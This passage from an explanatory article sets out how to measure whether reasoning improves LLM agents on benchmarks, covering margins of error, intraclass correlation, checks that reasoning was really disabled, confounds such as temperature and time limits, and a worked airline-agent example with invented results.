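| 20 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.9 |

Repeated runs help a lot at first because the random variation between runs is much larger than the variation between tasks, as is common in practice. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) compared all pairs of models on a range of benchmarks and found that the noise from random answers was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. After five or ten runs per task, though, the money is better spent on adding new tasks.

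With a fixed number of attempts, spreading them over more tasks always gives a better estimate of the average effect. In this example, with 500 attempts per version, running 500 tasks once each gives a margin of 5.1 points, compared with 6.2 for running 100 tasks five times each. But one run per task can't measure pass^5, so a developer who cares about repeated success has to accept a wider margin on the average.

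The developer can estimate the standard error without knowing $s$ or $v$. For each task, they average each version's runs and subtract one average from the other. They then divide the standard deviation of these differences by $\sqrt{N}$, which gives a standard error that covers both kinds of variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends using the differences on individual questions because they cancel out the difficulty that both versions face. In the 100-task example with five runs, comparing only the two overall averages would widen the margin for similar tasks from 6.2 to about 9 points.

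Five runs on each of 100 tasks should count as a sample of 100, not 500, when calculating a margin of error. Mustahsan and colleagues give a formula that mistakenly divides by the total number of runs. They ran GPT-5 on 50 questions, 64 times each, and it answered 77.3% correctly. Their formula would give a margin of 1.5 points, but the margin in their table is about 8.5 points, nearly six times as wide, because there they correctly treated the questions as the sample. Software that resamples the data to calculate margins should likewise draw whole tasks, with all their runs, instead of individual runs.

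If the phone tasks are a sample of what users might ask, and we treat the results at each setting as independent, the margin of error on a difference between two GPT-5.4 settings is about 8 points. The 12.4-point gain from high effort exceeds that margin, but the 7-point gain from medium effort does not. Comparing the settings task by task would probably give a narrower margin and might show whether the medium-effort gain is real.

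### Intraclass correlation

Mustahsan and colleagues also propose a way to describe how consistent an agent is. Results vary partly because some tasks are harder than others and partly because the agent succeeds on some runs of a task and fails on others. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2},$$

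where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between tasks and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between runs of the same task. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks has an ICC of 1. An agent with an 80% chance on every task has an ICC of 0.

They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each question from GAIA and from a sample of FRAMES, which tests whether a model can find and combine facts from several documents. The last column below, calculated from their variances, gives the probability that two runs of the same question give different results.

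| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, easiest level | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 16% |
| GAIA, easiest level | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 11% |
| GAIA, hardest level | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 9% |
| GAIA, hardest level | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 19% |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.735 | 13% |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.496 | 18% |

On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-5's ICC was twice GPT-4o's, which Mustahsan and colleagues describe as a dramatic improvement in consistency, but two runs by GPT-5 disagreed about twice as often as two by GPT-4o. GPT-4o failed nearly every question nearly every time, so its results hardly varied, and most of that small variation came from random successes. With a success rate of $\mu$ and within-question variance $\sigma_w^2$, the ICC is roughly $1 - \sigma_w^2/(\mu(1-\mu))$, so it can rise just because the success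 rate has moved closer to 50%.

This is a problem for anyone who uses the ICC to judge reasoning, since reasoning may change the success rate as well. Mustahsan and colleagues advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also improves, but their own FRAMES results are a counterexample. GPT-5's ICC was much lower than GPT-4o's, but its accuracy was almost 14 points higher. The margin of error for those 50 questions, with 64 runs each, is only about 1.4 points, so the gain was real even though GPT-5 was less consistent. The variance between runs of the same task, or the disagreement rate in the last column, measures consistency more directly.

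The ICC estimates are also too high when there are few runs. GPT-4o's ICC on the hardest questions was 0.428 with two runs and 0.304 with 64. Some tasks have lucky runs and others unlucky ones, and the formula treats this luck as a difference in difficulty. As with outcome consistency, a fair comparison needs the same number of runs for each version.

### Checking that reasoning was really off

Switching reasoning off doesn't always stop a model from reasoning. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave six models yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions and examined any text before the answer. The open-ended questions were mathematics problems, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out some explicit reasoning in 99.9% of its responses to them with its thinking mode disabled. This reasoning appeared in the ordinary reply instead of the separate trace.

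In one example, a rectangle is twice as long as it is wide, and the model has to find its area from the length of its diagonal. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B writes the equation, solves it for the width and multiplies the sides before choosing option C. When the prompt also tells the model to answer without reasoning, it writes only the letter.

That stricter instruction worked less well on open-ended questions, where it reduced the share of responses with visible reasoning only from 99.7% to 62.0%. It also lowered average accuracy by about 15 points across the five models with thinking fully disabled. Forcing responses to begin with "The answer is" lowered accuracy on these questions by 51 points in the four models tested. Part of that loss came from the format, because some responses left the answer box empty or put the reasoning inside it.

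When Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions as yes-or-no questions, so that the model only had to judge a proposed answer, the share of Qwen3-32B's answers given without visible reasoning rose from 10.5% to 62.5%, with almost no change in accuracy. None of these tests involved tools. An agent choosing from a short list of functions may behave more like a model answering multiple-choice questions, and one writing a database query may behave more like a model solving an open-ended problem, but that would need testing.

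For an airline agent, the equivalent would be a message such as "This is a basic economy ticket, so I can't change the flight", written just before the next action. If the version without reasoning often does this, the experiment compares reasoning in a separate trace with brief reasoning in the reply. The result can still help a developer decide whether to pay for the setting, but it doesn't measure the effect of reasoning itself and probably understates it.

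Wang and colleagues checked more carefully than most whether the thinking setting took effect. When they compared models' progress reports with thinking on and off, they required each model to return some reasoning with thinking on, and recorded its length. They excluded two models that mixed their reasoning into the answer. They drew their conclusions from four others, leaving out GPT-5.5 because it doesn't reveal its reasoning and its responses were about as long with thinking on as with it off.

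In those four, thinking changed the share of correct reports at intermediate stages by between −12.5 and +7.5 points, and the models still tended to report badly in the middle of a task. Although thinking was turned on, the traces averaged only 114 to 218 characters, or a sentence or two, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of long traces.

In their other tests, Wang and colleagues didn't request thinking from some models. Claude Sonnet 5 still used reasoning tokens on 64% of its calls and GPT-5.6 Sol on 82%, with medians of 68 and 56 tokens on those calls. Qi found that even 32 tokens were enough to change many of a small model's function calls. GPT-6 Astra doesn't allow users to disable reasoning, but at the lowest effort it used reasoning on only 1% of calls, so it came closer to no reasoning than the other two models did when nobody had asked them to reason.

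A developer should log reasoning token counts on every call and read a sample of the text before tool calls. If the provider doesn't report token counts, a clear difference in output length or response time is weaker evidence that the reasoning setting had an effect. Without any such evidence, the result shows only how the agent performed under that setting, not whether reasoning helped.

If a model reasons in some runs despite being told not to, those runs should stay in the comparison, and the report should state how often this happened. Discarding them would bias the comparison, because a model that decides for itself when to reason may do so mostly on difficult tasks, and the version without reasoning would be left with an easier set.

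### Other differences that look like effects of reasoning

Time and token limits can cause a run to fail when it would otherwise have succeeded. Mustahsan and colleagues stopped any attempt that reached 120 seconds and counted it as wrong. This is reasonable if a real user would give up by then, but it puts the slower version at a disadvantage. It may also have made GPT-5 look less consistent, if some of its runs finished just before the limit and others would have finished just after. A limit on output tokens can also end a trace before the model reaches its tool call, which may have happened to the reasoning model in Soni's test of skipped calls. Timed-out runs should still count as failures, since excluding them would make the slower version look better than it is. Rerunning the affected tasks with a generous limit shows whether the original limit caused the failures.

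Temperature can also differ between the versions. Rabanser and colleagues ran reasoning models at their providers' defaults and set the others to 0 where they could. Reducing the temperature to 0 lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by at least 11 points, as large a difference as many reported effects of reasoning. The safest choice is to run both versions at the same temperature, matching the fixed default if one of them has one.

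Using two separately trained models as stand-ins for an agent with and without reasoning is even riskier. DeepSWE-preview is Qwen3-32B with further training in software repair, so comparing the two shows how much training can affect results and how much the measured difference depends on other settings. The table shows the share of bugs each model fixed in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments.

| Harness and temperature | Qwen3-32B | DeepSWE-preview |
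|---|---|---|
| Simple harness, recommended temperatures | 16.4% | 31.4% |
| Simple harness, temperature 0 | 16.4% | 20.4% |
| DeepSWE's training harness, recommended temperatures | 23.9% | 34.4% |
| DeepSWE's training harness, temperature 0 | 22.3% | 19.2% |

The extra training appears to add 15 points in the first row and subtract 3 in the last. The comparisons with distilled models in the tool-hallucination tests have the same weakness. Comparing a single model with reasoning turned on and off is a much better test, provided its developers trained it to work both ways.

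Faults in the simulated user can also affect the comparison. Ma and colleagues repeated their analysis without the tasks on which the simulated user had misbehaved. GPT-5.4's success rate rose to 33.5% without reasoning and 45.8% at high effort, which left the gap almost unchanged. This is reassuring, but the analysis excluded 49 tasks from one version and 46 from the other, and they may not have been the same tasks. An agent can also cause the user to misbehave by sending confusing messages, and excluding the task then hides the agent's fault. Fixing the simulated user and running both versions again is better than excluding tasks.

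### Reporting the result

Suppose the airline tests its agent on 100 past requests, running each version five times per request. The results below are invented but fit the margins calculated for 100 tasks.

| Measure | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 310 of 500 (62.0%) | 338 of 500 (67.6%) |
| Requests solved in all five runs | 29 | 34 |
| Runs that reached the step limit | 45 | 15 |
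| Average cost per run | $0.10 | $0.16 |

The pass@1 gain of 5.6 points exceeds the margin of 4.8 for these requests, so reasoning probably helped with them. But the gain is less than the margin of 6.2 for similar requests, so the airline can't yet be confident that reasoning will help future customers. Testing more past requests would do more to settle this than rerunning the same 100.

The pass^5 gain of five requests could easily be due to chance. This measure is noisy because a request with four successes in five runs counts the same as one with none. If repeated success matters most, the airline should base the size of the test on pass^5 from the start, using a pilot test to see how much the measure varies.

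The version with reasoning cost $30 more over its 500 runs and succeeded 28 more times, so each additional success cost about $1.07. That is cheap if a failed conversation takes ten minutes of an employee's time.

The third row shows that 30 fewer runs reached the step limit with reasoning, about as many as the additional successes. Reasoning may therefore have helped mainly by getting the agent to finish sooner. To test this, the airline could rerun the version without reasoning with a higher limit. If most of those 30 runs then succeed, raising the limit may be cheaper than using reasoning.
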